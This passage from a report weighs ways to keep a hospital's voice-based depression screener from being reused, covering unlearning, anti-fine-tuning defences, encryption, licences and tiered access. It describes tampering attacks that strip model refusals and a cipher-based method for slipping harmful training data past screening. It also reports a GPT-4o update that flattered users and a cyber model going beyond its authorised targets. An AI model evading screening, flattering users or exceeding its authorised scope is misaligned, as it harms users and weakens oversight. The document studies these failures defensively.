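Their test distinguishes relearning from ordinary learning better than a single set of questions. They unlearned a whole set of facts, fine-tuned the model on 80% of them, and measured whether its accuracy on the other 20% rose. The two groups of facts were as unrelated as possible, so a higher score on the second group should mean that the model had kept some of the unlearned knowledge. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about cyberattacks, where guessing gives about 25%. MLP Breaking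 is an unlearning method that changes the output of one part of each layer.

| Method | General knowledge | Restricted questions after unlearning | Restricted questions after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 57.6% | |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

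The full combination kept almost all the general knowledge, and relearning restored little of what had been removed. The result was better still on biology, where the score rose only from 22.8% to 26.4%. But most of the improvement came from CIR, and adding MCU to plain RMU lowered the score after relearning by less than a point. Rosati and colleagues left CIR out of their comparison because nobody had published a model treated with it, so it is unclear how many steps CIR would add in their test. Xiao and colleagues say that prompts designed to get round the unlearning, or compressing the weights, might still restore the knowledge.

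Chen, Hsieh and colleagues set selected weights to zero. They chose weights that matter for the text to be forgotten but little for anything else, because fine-tuning can barely change a weight whose input is inactive on the fine-tuning data. On a model with 14 billion weights, accuracy on the cyberattack questions fell from 58% to 43% and stayed at 42% after fine-tuning on harmless data. General knowledge also fell substantially, from 79% to 67%. Chen and colleagues expect less protection against an attacker who has the forbidden data, because that data activates those inputs.

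Reisizadeh and colleagues train the model against probes on several of its layers, much as Song and Shmatikov did when they censored a face classifier. After 75 steps of fine-tuning, their model's score for reproducing forgotten news articles word for word rose from 0.9 to 26.8, compared with a rise from 0 to 41.3 for a rival method designed to resist relearning. They describe their result as a 61% reduction from the rival's, but the scores give 35%. On the fictional authors, their method ended level with NPO.

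Other recent results are mixed. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changed how each training step adjusts the weights. This kept one NPO model close to a model that had never trained on the forgotten data, even while an attacker fine-tuned it on a tenth of that data. The method in *BLADE* (2026) was much better than rival methods at making models forget fictional authors, but its results still worsened under relearning. A good score before fine-tuning is therefore a poor predictor of the score afterwards.

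A model can also resist relearning because it has become bad at learning in general, as *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) points out. A tester can check for this by also fine-tuning the model on a harmless new task. The hospital might not mind such damage in a single-purpose model, unless it later has to adapt the screener to a new kind of telephone.

### What unlearning could do for the voice model

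The hospital has a good reason to remove the screener's ability to recognise speakers, since doctors don't need it and an insurer could use it to match anonymous recordings to its customers. The hospital could train a probe to identify speakers from the model's activations, then train the model until the best probe fails while the depression scores stay accurate. It could then run a large collection of ordinary speech through the model and train a fresh network on the scores.

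Distillation would also ease the hospital's shortage of labelled recordings. The new network learns from the suppressed model's scores, so the hospital could train it on any speech it may lawfully process.

It is uncertain whether this would work for voices. The experiments above mostly removed facts, or a language that the wanted task did not need. To score depression, the fresh network has to learn about pitch, pace and tone, which also help to tell people apart. Song and Shmatikov trained their gender classifier from random weights, and it was still a useful starting point for identifying faces. Distillation can remove abilities of Whisper that the screener never used, but not features that the depression score depends on.

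Skills may also be easier to relearn than facts. In Xiao and colleagues' test, fine-tuning on some facts did not directly teach the model the others. But if an insurer fine-tunes the screener to estimate age, every labelled call teaches the skill the insurer wants to use on the next caller. The hospital therefore has to repeat its fine-tuning tests on the unlearned model. It would also have to destroy the earlier version, which still has everything that unlearning removed.

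Unlearning must preserve the depression score because the score is the product, and the retain term in the loss function rewards the model for giving the same score as before. An insurer that runs the screener on its hotline after unlearning therefore still gets the score it wanted.

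## Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually reverses unlearning. A developer can try to prevent this by simulating the fine-tuning before release. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on a restricted task, measures how well that worked, and adjusts the original so that the next attempt works less well. This is the oldest form of non-fine-tunable training, which aims to make later fine-tuning on restricted tasks fail or take as much work as training a new model from scratch.

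### Simulating the reuser

The idea grew out of non-transferable learning, which tries to make a model bad at a restricted task as released. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, give its basic form as

min over θ of [error on permitted data − λ · error on restricted data]

where θ stands for the model's weights and λ for how much the developer cares about failure on the restricted data. Nothing in this formula concerns what happens after release. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a model protected in this way, it reached 84.4% on the restricted task, practically the same as an unprotected model.

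Their own method, SOPHON, puts the fine-tuning into the formula:

min over θ of [μ · error on permitted data − error on restricted data *after fine-tuning*]

The second term is hard to calculate because fine-tuning is itself a long training run. SOPHON therefore estimates it by simulation, alternating between two loops:

1. **Suppression.** The program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for 50 steps on restricted examples, and records its error on other restricted examples after each step. It then shifts the original model's weights in a direction that should make those errors larger.
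2. **Reinforcement.** The program trains the shifted model on permitted examples to repair the damage to its own task.

Deng and colleagues repeated this 800 times. They chose the learning rate and batch size for each simulated run at random, and replaced the model's last layer in some runs, so that the protection would not depend on one way of fine-tuning. Calculating exactly how a change to the original model affects the fine-tuned copy takes a lot of computation, so they used an approximation, which they say may be less accurate.

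They also had to replace cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for training classifiers. Cross-entropy is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Each training step then pushes on the model's output with a force proportional to 1 − *p*. This suits ordinary training, because the steps become gentler as the model improves. The suppression loop aims to make *p* small, so the force grows as the loop succeeds, from 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 to 0.9 when *p* is 0.1. In their trials with cross-entropy, the loss jumped around or became undefined (NaN).

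Deng and colleagues instead minimised −log(1 − *p*), which they call inverse cross-entropy. This also drives *p* towards zero, but the force is now proportional to *p*, so it fades as the model gets worse. Another of their loss functions pushes the model to give every category the same probability, and its force fades in the same way. They used the two in more than 200 runs without any instability.

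### What the simulation achieved

In the main experiment, the permitted and restricted tasks both involved sorting photographs into ten categories, but the restricted task used a different collection, CIFAR-10. After 20 passes through the restricted training data, the unprotected model was right 84.8% of the time, a model trained from scratch 62.7%, and the SOPHON model 15.2%. The residual advantage, the share of the head start that survives the lock, is about −2.1, so it counts as zero.

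The protection lowered accuracy on the permitted task from 99.6% to 96.2%, which raised the number of mistakes on the 500 test pictures from 2 to 19. Among the five network designs that Deng and colleagues tried, the smallest ended with the lowest accuracy, 91.2%. A hospital would have to check whether its screener would still be accurate enough after a similar drop, because a model with 71% sensitivity already misses 29% of the cases it should detect.

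In some of the other tests, the protection achieved very little because a model trained from scratch did about as well as the unprotected one. On handwritten digits, the SOPHON model reached only 11.8% accuracy, but a model trained from scratch reached 98.4% and the unprotected one 99.0%. Somebody who wanted to read digits could train a new model and lose less than a percentage point. With one of the network designs, the unprotected model did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 than a model trained from scratch, so it had no advantage for SOPHON to remove.

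### Where the protection weakened

The 15.2% depends on how the reuser trains, including the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns each gradient into a change in the weights. Deng and colleagues tried five optimisers. The last three in the table adapt the size of the change for each weight during training. With these, the SOPHON model's accuracy was still rising after 20 passes, so Deng and colleagues trained it for 30 more.

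| Optimiser | From scratch, 20 passes | Unprotected, 20 passes | SOPHON, 10 passes | SOPHON, 20 passes | SOPHON, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2% | 85.0% | 10.2% | 10.6% | not reported |
| Nesterov | 62.6% | 84.9% | 10.1% | 10.4% | not reported |
| Adagrad | 64.2% | 84.6% | 9.9% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 87.3% | 17.6% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 89.9% | 10.0% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

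When fine-tuned with Adam, the SOPHON model still performed at chance after ten passes through the data, but then learned the task. SOPHON also uses Adam in its simulation, so the choice of optimiser alone cannot explain the failure. The simulated runs lasted 50 steps, whereas 20 passes took 5,000 steps. The simulation probably trained the model to resist little more than the beginning of a fine-tuning run.

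Deng and colleagues describe the final results as "slightly better than training from scratch" and put the difference at 10.1 to 13.4 percentage points. Measured against the unprotected model's scores after 20 passes, when these had levelled off, that is a residual advantage of about 0.4 with Adam and 0.6 with Adadelta, above the maximum of 0.2 promised by the hospital in the earlier example. The reuser does need about ten times as many passes as someone who trains from scratch, as Deng and colleagues point out, but the extra passes take little compute on a model this small.

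The results with Adagrad averaged 49.8% over five runs, but the standard deviation was 32 points, so the average is a poor guide to any single run. The learning rate also mattered. At the highest rate tested, the SOPHON model reached 39% and the unprotected model 42%, both with huge variation, so the lock made no measurable difference. Both models also trained badly at that rate, so someone reusing the model would have little reason to choose it.

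SOPHON also works on image generators. Deng and colleagues trained one on everyday pictures and tried to stop it from learning to generate faces. Over 20 passes through a collection of celebrity portraits, its error fell from 0.990 to 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a generator trained from scratch. The error was still falling when they stopped training.

### Naming the task in advance

A developer can use SOPHON only against tasks it has thought of and can supply examples for. The hospital could simulate an insurer who wants to estimate age, but for one who wants to predict claims, it would have to use hospital admissions as a substitute. It could not simulate a use that nobody had foreseen, such as detecting faked voices.

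The experiments also gave the defender an advantage it would not have in real use. Deng and colleagues split each restricted collection in half and gave one half to SOPHON and the other to the simulated reuser, so the defender trained on as much data as the reuser had, from exactly the same source. In practice, an insurer's hotline calls would differ from anything the hospital has recorded.

A more basic difficulty is that the permitted and restricted tasks in these experiments used different pictures. A network could meet SOPHON's objective partly by treating CIFAR-10 pictures differently from the photographs it is supposed to sort. The hospital's screener can't rely on such a difference, because the doctor and the insurer both send in voice recordings, and the features that reveal depression overlap with those that reveal age. The hospital most needs to know whether SOPHON can separate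 two tasks on the same inputs, and the image classification experiments don't answer that question. Deng and colleagues list audio among the areas where they hope others will try the method.

### Later tests by other researchers

Hong and colleagues built a common test for non-transferable methods, covering five methods, including SOPHON, and 15 kinds of attack. They found the methods' resistance unsatisfactory. They also warn that fine-tuning on the *permitted* task may destroy the protection, a danger SOPHON's own evaluation left out. In earlier work, Hong and others had shown that this can happen with two older methods, using less than 10% of the original training data. If the same holds for newer methods, a clinic that fine-tunes the screener on its own depression patients could accidentally unlock age estimation.

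*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four related methods, though not SOPHON. "Immunization" is another name for changing a model before release so that it resists unwanted fine-tuning. Most such methods, like SOPHON, train the model against a simulated attacker. Li and colleagues tested what happens when the real attacker behaves differently. They changed one thing at a time: the attacker's examples, the training settings (such as the learning rate), or how the weights are written (keeping the function they compute the same).

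Each of these changes substantially weakened the protection. In many cases, the immunised model learned the restricted task nearly as well as an untreated one, and in some at least as quickly. In one test, image generators had been treated to prevent them from learning to imitate Van Gogh. The treatment worked against the attacker its developers had simulated, but failed when the attacker behaved differently.

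A different collection of Van Gogh's paintings still shows the same style, so a lock that works against one collection but fails against another has blocked only a dataset, not the ability to imitate the style. The hospital should therefore collect its test data separately from the data it uses to build the lock, and preferably have someone else collect the test data.

Papers on newer methods include somewhat better tests. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a defence for language models that held up across a range of learning rates and training lengths, and also checks that the model can still learn harmless tasks. This is good practice, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that tests need to vary the data as well as the settings. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) includes an add-on that restores the protected model's normal performance without further training. One of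 its attacks fine-tunes only the model's last five layers. Resisting a partial attack is weak evidence that a model would resist a full one, because Deng and colleagues' unprotected classifier learned far less when they trained only its last layer.

### A secret mask

Instead of simulating particular tasks, a developer can try to make a model hard to fine-tune for anything. This is the aim of private-mask pre-training, which *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* proposed in February 2026. It has to begin with an untrained model:

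1. The developer trains the model briefly and notes which weights have the largest gradients. It stops when the list of the top 70% has become stable.
2. The developer trains only those weights on the full training data. The other 30% keep their random starting values, though they still take part in every calculation.
3. The developer releases all the weights together and keeps the list, called the mask, secret.

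Someone who fine-tunes the released model doesn't know which weights were trained, so they normally change all of them. The theory is that training brought the trained weights to values where small changes do little harm, but never did this for the frozen weights, so changing those disrupts the rest of the model. Someone with the mask knows which weights were frozen and can avoid changing them.

The mathematical argument for this is incomplete. It concerns the model's error on its original training text, while someone reusing the model cares about its performance on a new task. It also concludes that a small enough training step will, on average, increase the error on the original text. But the effect of a very small step is roughly proportional to its size, and the proof sketch does not establish whether that effect raises or lowers the error.

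The largest model in the experiments had the design of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. The table shows its accuracy before and after someone without the mask fine-tuned all its weights, and compares the improvement with that of a normally trained model. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Task | Normal model | Masked model | Share of the normal gain that survived |
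|---|---|---|---|
| Tell positive from negative film reviews (SST-2) | 50.7% → 83.1% | 50.8% → 76.0% | 78% |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI, matched) | 36.8% → 71.2% | 32.8% → 59.5% | 78% |
| Recognise duplicate questions (QQP) | 36.8% → 86.5% | 38.7% → 78.2% | 80% |
| Decide whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 50.6% → 79.4% | 50.7% → 63.8% | 45% |

On three of these four tasks, almost four fifths of the gain survived, so "non-fine-tunable" overstates the model's resistance. The share of the gain that survived differs from the residual advantage, because a model trained from scratch would also gain something. If such a model reached 70% on the film reviews, for example, the residual advantage would be (76.0 − 70) / (83.1 − 70), or about 0.46. The study gives no from-scratch scores, so the true value could be higher or lower.

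The first number in each pair is close to what a model would get by guessing. Guessing gets about 50% on the film reviews and 33% on the MNLI task, which has three possible answers. Neither model could do these tasks before fine-tuning, so their equal scores at that stage are little evidence that the mask left the model's abilities intact. Perhaps the masked model fine-tunes less well because 30% of it was never trained, which made it a slightly worse model overall. Comparing the models on tasks both can already do would help to rule this out.

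The hospital could apply this method only to a model that it trains from random weights. It could not apply it to a screener built on Whisper, because OpenAI has already trained Whisper's weights. Keeping the mask secret would also stop clinics with a good reason to adapt the model from doing so. The hospital could share the mask with those clinics, but any of them could pass it on.

### Resistance as slow training

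SOPHON and the secret mask rely on different explanations of why fine-tuning should fail. Rosati and colleagues offer one explanation for the whole field. In their account, known methods only increase the number of training steps needed to learn a task, and none makes learning it impossible. The useful questions are therefore what determines the number of steps and how far a defender can raise it.

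A developer could try to slow training down by trapping the model at a point from which every small change makes it worse at the restricted task. Deng and colleagues describe SOPHON's aim this way. Rosati and colleagues argue that such traps are rare in large networks and very hard to find, and that training with some added randomness can escape them. The SOPHON model that stayed at 10% for ten passes and then reached 76% is consistent with this argument. A developer could also try to move the weights further from values that suit the restricted task, but a broadly trained model is already close to good values for most tasks, and past attempts to increase the distance have failed.

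That leaves curvature. Training is like walking downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error. Where the surface curves sharply, a long step overshoots the bottom and ends higher up the other side, so only short steps are safe. Even for the best possible method that looks only at the slope, on a simple bowl-shaped surface, the guaranteed number of steps is about

√(2 · *L* · *d*² / ε)

where *L* is the greatest curvature, *d* the distance to the best weights, and ε the error that the trainer is willing to accept. Multiplying the curvature by a million therefore multiplies the number of steps by a thousand. In practice, there is also a limit to how short the steps can be. Many language models learn nothing below a learning rate of about one millionth, so a developer who makes every larger rate unsafe has blocked ordinary training altogether.

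### SpecDef

Rosati and colleagues turned this into a method called SpecDef. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches the input by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are the matrix's singular values. SpecDef picks a few layers, multiplies the largest singular values in each by a large number, such as 10,000, and adds a layer that shrinks the result back to its original size. The model therefore gives the same answers as before, but the surface on which any further training takes place is far more sharply curved.

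The procedure needs no training data and no list of restricted tasks. It took less than 15 seconds for a language model with 20 billion weights. Even with a multiplier of a billion, scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most about one percentage point.

Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a model treated with ELM, which had been the quickest to relearn, and repeated the test that had reversed every unlearning method within about 66 steps. With a multiplier of 10,000, none of 15 runs at five learning rates recovered the forgotten biology. In each run, the model's predictions of ordinary text became much worse, usually by the first check after ten steps. So the training broke the model rather than merely slowing down. Rosati and colleagues reasonably count this as a success, since a broken model is of no use to an attacker. SpecDef also stopped an image generator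 from relearning nudity, which an earlier defence, IMMA, had only partly prevented.

The multiplier has to be big enough, because one that is too small can help the attacker. Sharper curvature comes with larger gradients, which make the model learn faster unless they are large enough to break it. In one test of training away a language model's refusals, a multiplier of 1,000 shortened the average run from 293 steps to 33, though at least one of the three runs also damaged the model.

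SpecDef blocks all further training, harmless or not. This is a serious drawback for a general model that people want to adapt, but less so for a screener meant to do one thing. The bigger problem for the hospital is probes, which only read the model's activations. SpecDef is built to leave the model's calculations unchanged, so the 64 numbers near the end of a screener like Kintsugi's should be as informative as before, and the insurer could still train its own small network on them. SOPHON at least addresses this case, since its protected classifier stayed at about 10% when Deng and colleagues trained only a new last layer.

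### A limit on slowing training down

Rosati and colleagues then proved a limit that applies to SpecDef and to the broad class of defences that work by making the error surface more sharply curved. An opponent who knows enough about how such a defence works can restore fast training, with effort that grows only linearly with the size of the model. The proof assumes a fairly standard kind of network.

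Undoing the protection took modest computing resources in the researchers' experiments. They protected every layer of a small language model, which had 360 million weights before treatment, and then tried to undo the protection themselves. Depending on the multiplier, this required working with a model about four to ten times as big as the protected one. In the most demanding case, the memory needed rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A gaming graphics card can handle that, so it would use very little of the €20,000 budget that the hospital's specification allows the reuser. Increasing the multiplier doesn't help much, because the resources needed to undo the protection rise only with the multiplier's logarithm.

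Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety from security. Safety means preventing accidents by people who are not trying to defeat the lock, such as a clinic that fine-tunes a model on its letters and unintentionally restores something the hospital had removed. SpecDef would stop that clinic. Security means stopping people who are trying to defeat the lock, and here the limit applies. An insurer that hires a competent engineer to estimate its callers' ages with the hospital's model falls into this second group.

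### TamperBench

Defences are hard to compare because their developers test them differently. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), developers often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of hostile fine-tuning, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. The paper adds that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

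In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight language models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two are ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, six are fine-tuning meant to remove a model's refusals, and one interferes with the activations while the model runs. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general knowledge score by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, an attack could look successful when it had only produced a model that agrees to every request but has lost its general knowledge. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for a full and convincing answer.

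All 21 models scored above 0.74 after their worst attack. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence. The undefended version scored 0.88 after its worst attack. The best of the five defences was TAR, which, like SOPHON, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning. It lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model's general knowledge score was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. The model defended with CRL, which extends circuit breaking, kept its general knowledge and withstood harmless fine-tuning better, with an average score of 0.26 instead of 0.35, but CRL made practically no difference against hostile fine-tuning. The other three defences generally failed.

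Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models with about eight billion weights each. The table ranks the defences by how useful they were.

| Defence | Average score after hostile tampering | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on one model, no improvement on the other two | Its published version lost more than half its general knowledge score |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended model on the two models compared | Vary by method and model |
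| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Still at least 0.70 on the Llama models | General knowledge on those models fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 |

Some defences did better against a weak attack, which used 2% harmful examples and at most 64 training steps. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings for that attack, Booster lowered one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. The same tuning did not help against a full-strength attack, after which every defended model scored at least 0.82. This fits Rosati and colleagues' distinction, since a weak attack resembles an accident.

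These results don't carry over directly to the hospital. TamperBench measures whether a model will again answer requests it was trained to refuse, and the model usually still contains the knowledge needed to answer them. The hospital wants a model that is no help in learning a new task. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) draws the same distinction and notes that earlier defences mainly preserve refusals. Preventing a model from learning something new might be easier than preventing it from revealing knowledge it already contains, as the better results of filtered training data suggest. But it might be harder for voices, because the insurer's task uses the same features as the doctor's.

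### Defences that don't rely on slow training

Since the limit covers only methods that slow training down, Rosati and colleagues suggest looking for other kinds of defence. *Fool's Gold* (2026) tests a deceptive one, which lets an attacker remove a model's refusals but makes the model then give wrong answers to dangerous questions. The study checked whether an attacker could repair the answers by fine-tuning the model on correct, harmless examples. Even after ten times as much of this fine-tuning as in the first attempt, the model made disastrous mistakes about twice as often as an undefended model, which made them in about 20% of its answers. The repair mostly replaced wrong figures with vague ones. The test covered only one model and one simple fine-tuning recipe.

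Deception would be a poor choice for the hospital. The insurer knows its customers' ages and would quickly notice that the estimates were wrong, whereas someone trying to build a weapon can't easily check an answer. If the insurer didn't notice, it would price policies on false information, which would harm the applicants.

Cryptography could in principle offer firmer protection. With functional encryption, someone with the right key can learn the result of one particular calculation on encrypted data and nothing else. This would suit a single-purpose model very well, because the user would get the depression score but no activations to probe and no readable weights to fine-tune. Rosati and colleagues mention this only as a direction for research.

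Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, is more developed. Casper and colleagues describe how a developer could release an encrypted model but keep the sole ability to encrypt inputs for it. Existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise calls cryptographic and hardware methods promising, but notes that nobody has yet demonstrated them on the largest models.

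A depression screener is much smaller than those. If each weight takes up four bytes, Kintsugi's 736-megabyte file holds about 184 million weights, several times too many for today's systems. A hospital with enough recordings to train a smaller network from scratch might get below the limit. The hospital would then have to encrypt every recording before a clinic could score it, so it would need to run a service for as long as anyone used the model.

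## Keeping the weights and controlling who may use them

A hospital that has to encrypt every recording before a clinic can score it gets a say in each use of its model, including each use of the depression score. A change to the weights can't do this, because the score *f*(*x*) depends only on the recording *x*. Before running the model, a service can also check who the user *u* is and what evidence *e* comes with the request, such as an appointment number:

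answer(*u*, *e*, *x*) = *f*(*x*) if the rules allow *u* and *e*, otherwise a refusal

Access control is the only technical measure that can restrict same-function reuse, because it lets the service give the doctor and the insurer different answers for the same recording. But the user's aim is still not an input. The service can check identities and records, but it has to rely on what users say they will do with the answer.

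### Open weights with a restrictive licence

The loosest arrangement is to publish the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. Kintsugi's Apache licence doesn't forbid any, but some developers use Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which do. The image generator Stable Diffusion was released under one in 2022. Among other things, that licence forbids using the model for fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, and anyone who passes the model on must pass on the restrictions too.

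A hospital could forbid use in insurance and hiring in the same way. That would give it grounds to sue, which may be enough to deter a large insurer with a cautious legal department. The licence wouldn't change the file, so the insurer could still run, probe and fine-tune it. Under Stable Diffusion's clause, an insurer could have an employee confirm each premium and argue that the decision wasn't fully automated. Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled. If it doesn't, the licence may bind only people who agreed to it, and not someone who got the file from a friend.

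Licences do little to stop people who aren't afraid of being sued. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids using the model to exploit or harm minors. Yet Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

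Honest researchers lose little under such a licence, since they can still download and examine everything. Their main difficulty is working out whether a vaguely worded restriction covers their project.

### Downloads for vetted users

A developer can instead send the weights only to people it has vetted. This keeps out casual misusers and gives the developer a list of people to investigate if something goes wrong. But a vetted user can do anything with the file that an unvetted one could, including giving it away. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for it. About a week later someone posted the weights where anyone could download them, and Meta had no way to get them back.

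Medical researchers use a similar arrangement for data. PhysioNet, a collection of hospital records and other clinical data, requires users of its sensitive datasets to prove their identity, take a course in research ethics and sign an agreement. It also hosts some language models trained on clinical notes and applies the same requirements to their users. These requirements make sense for a model that might repeat its training text, but approval takes time, and people without the backing of an institution may find it harder to qualify.

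Vetting can also be a step towards full release. Casper and colleagues recommend widening access gradually, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still can. The hospital could give its screener to five research groups and ask them to look for abilities the hospital hadn't listed. Casper and colleagues also reviewed the documentation of the most-downloaded model families that ten organisations released in 2025, and none of it described staged release as a safety measure.

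Another option is to split the model. The clinic runs the early layers on its own computer and sends the activations to the hospital, which runs the rest, so the recording never leaves the clinic. But according to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a small model. An insurer could also attach a probe to the activations it computes, without reconstructing anything.

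### Queries through a service

A hospital that keeps all the weights on its own server prevents outside probing and fine-tuning, and it can log requests, cut off a user, or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

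If registration is open, anyone with an account can still buy the depression score, and a customer can use the scores to train a copy of the model. The hospital has to pay for servers for as long as doctors rely on them. Recordings of patients' voices leave the clinic, and researchers who want to examine the model get only its outputs.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through the service without giving them the weights. This makes new-function reuse possible again unless the company screens the training data, as OpenAI does. Halawi and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, evaded OpenAI's screening by teaching GPT-4 a cipher and then training it on harmful questions and answers written in that cipher. Each example looked harmless, but the resulting model followed 99% of harmful instructions written in the cipher. Casper and colleagues still list detecting disguised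 training data as an open problem.

Disguising data for the voice model would be simpler. A clinic that wants the hospital to adapt the screener would send recordings labeled 1 for depressed and 0 for not depressed. A clinic owned by the insurer could label everyone over 60 with a 1 and get back an age estimator. The hospital could compare the labels with its existing model's scores and reject the data if they hardly agree. But this would also reject an honest clinic whose patients the model scores inaccurately, and that clinic has the best reason to ask for fine-tuning.

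### Trusted access at the AI companies

The main AI laboratories also faced same-function reuse in cybersecurity, where a model that finds a flaw in a program is equally useful for repairing it and for breaking in. In 2026 they responded with trusted-access programmes, which give vetted customers abilities that other customers don't get. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's programme as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets access.

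OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how tiered access worked in May. The ordinary service refused to write code to exploit a published flaw, but a verified defender who made the same request got working code. When asked to try the exploit on a live target, the service offered the verified defender safer checks instead. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, complied.

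By August the programme had two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for work such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company compared how often its models carried out advanced requests of this kind:

| Model and access | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
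| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removed the filters around the model, but this made little difference to these requests because GPT-5.6 Sol itself had learned to refuse them. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model for the Red tier. If a vetted customer lends out its account, the borrower gets this model, which will do almost anything on the list.

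These percentages measure how much depends on a user's tier. Neither announcement gives figures for how often OpenAI approves the wrong person or how often an approved user misuses the model. False identities are a known problem. Anthropic complained about them in the distillation dispute, although those were ordinary accounts that nobody had vetted.

Later programmes added further checks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, initially only to selected Red customers, whose programs must by default connect from approved networks. OpenAI also trained the model to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised. In a test that surrounded a hard task with easy but forbidden targets, it went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. This is good evidence that a developer can train a model to respect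 a stated limit. But this protection depends on the researcher listing targets truthfully, because the model would treat a stranger's server as authorised if the researcher claimed to own it.

Google also gave vetted defenders the first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to Riley. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company divided its programme into three tiers in October, while its general models continued to block most cybersecurity work. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, about an earlier programme, Anthropic said it vetted users because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to release such abilities to everyone.

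This reduces users' privacy. Anthropic asks some users for a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. In July 2026 participants in its cybersecurity programme also had to let the company retain their data, according to *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. A service needs records to investigate misuse, but a clinic would find it hard to accept that somebody else must store its patients' voices. The hospital could limit the loss of privacy by keeping the appointment number and score and deleting the recording.

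### Access tied to an approved project

A service can approve a particular use as well as a user. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits customers to the research activities described in their approved application. Each customer organisation must name someone to oversee access and report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI may end the organisation's access at any time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced similar vetting for a specialised biology model. The model was at first available only to qualified businesses in the United States, but since September it has been available to eligible organisations worldwide.

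This comes close to a single-purpose commitment by the user, but it rests mainly on what the applicant tells OpenAI. The applicant warrants that its answers are true, and false information is a material breach of the contract, which helps OpenAI once it discovers a lie. The permitted activities are also broad, from vaccine development to "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means examining companies before investing in them.

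Biomedical databases have tied access to purposes for much longer. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, an archive of genetic studies in which each dataset has a code based on what its participants agreed to. One code allows general research, another only health research, and another only research on a named disease. Applicants describe their project, and a committee compares the description with the code. In 2025 the NIH restricted approved users from sharing generative AI models trained on this data, since a model may reveal some of the data.

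A committee can reject an honest applicant whose project doesn't fit the purpose. It is weaker against a dishonest one, and it can only enforce the purpose as written. UK Biobank, which also requires researchers to apply with a project, shared anonymised data with insurance companies. A committee will approve research by insurers if the scheme's stated purpose is broad enough to include it. UK Biobank has since moved most analysis onto its own online platform, where researchers can use the data without downloading them. This gives it better control over copies, but not over what people do with the results.

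The hospital could require approval for each project and set an end date for it, in addition to the appointment checks and query limits described earlier. Researchers would have to wait for approval and apply again whenever a project led somewhere unexpected. Kintsugi's team might never have noticed that its model could detect fake voices if every experiment had needed a committee's permission.

### Weights that run only inside attested hardware

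The hospital can also let clinics run the model on their own machines without giving them readable weights. Some processors can prove to a distant computer which program they are running, which is called attestation. The hospital first approves a program that loads the model, takes a recording and returns nothing except the score. The system then works like this:

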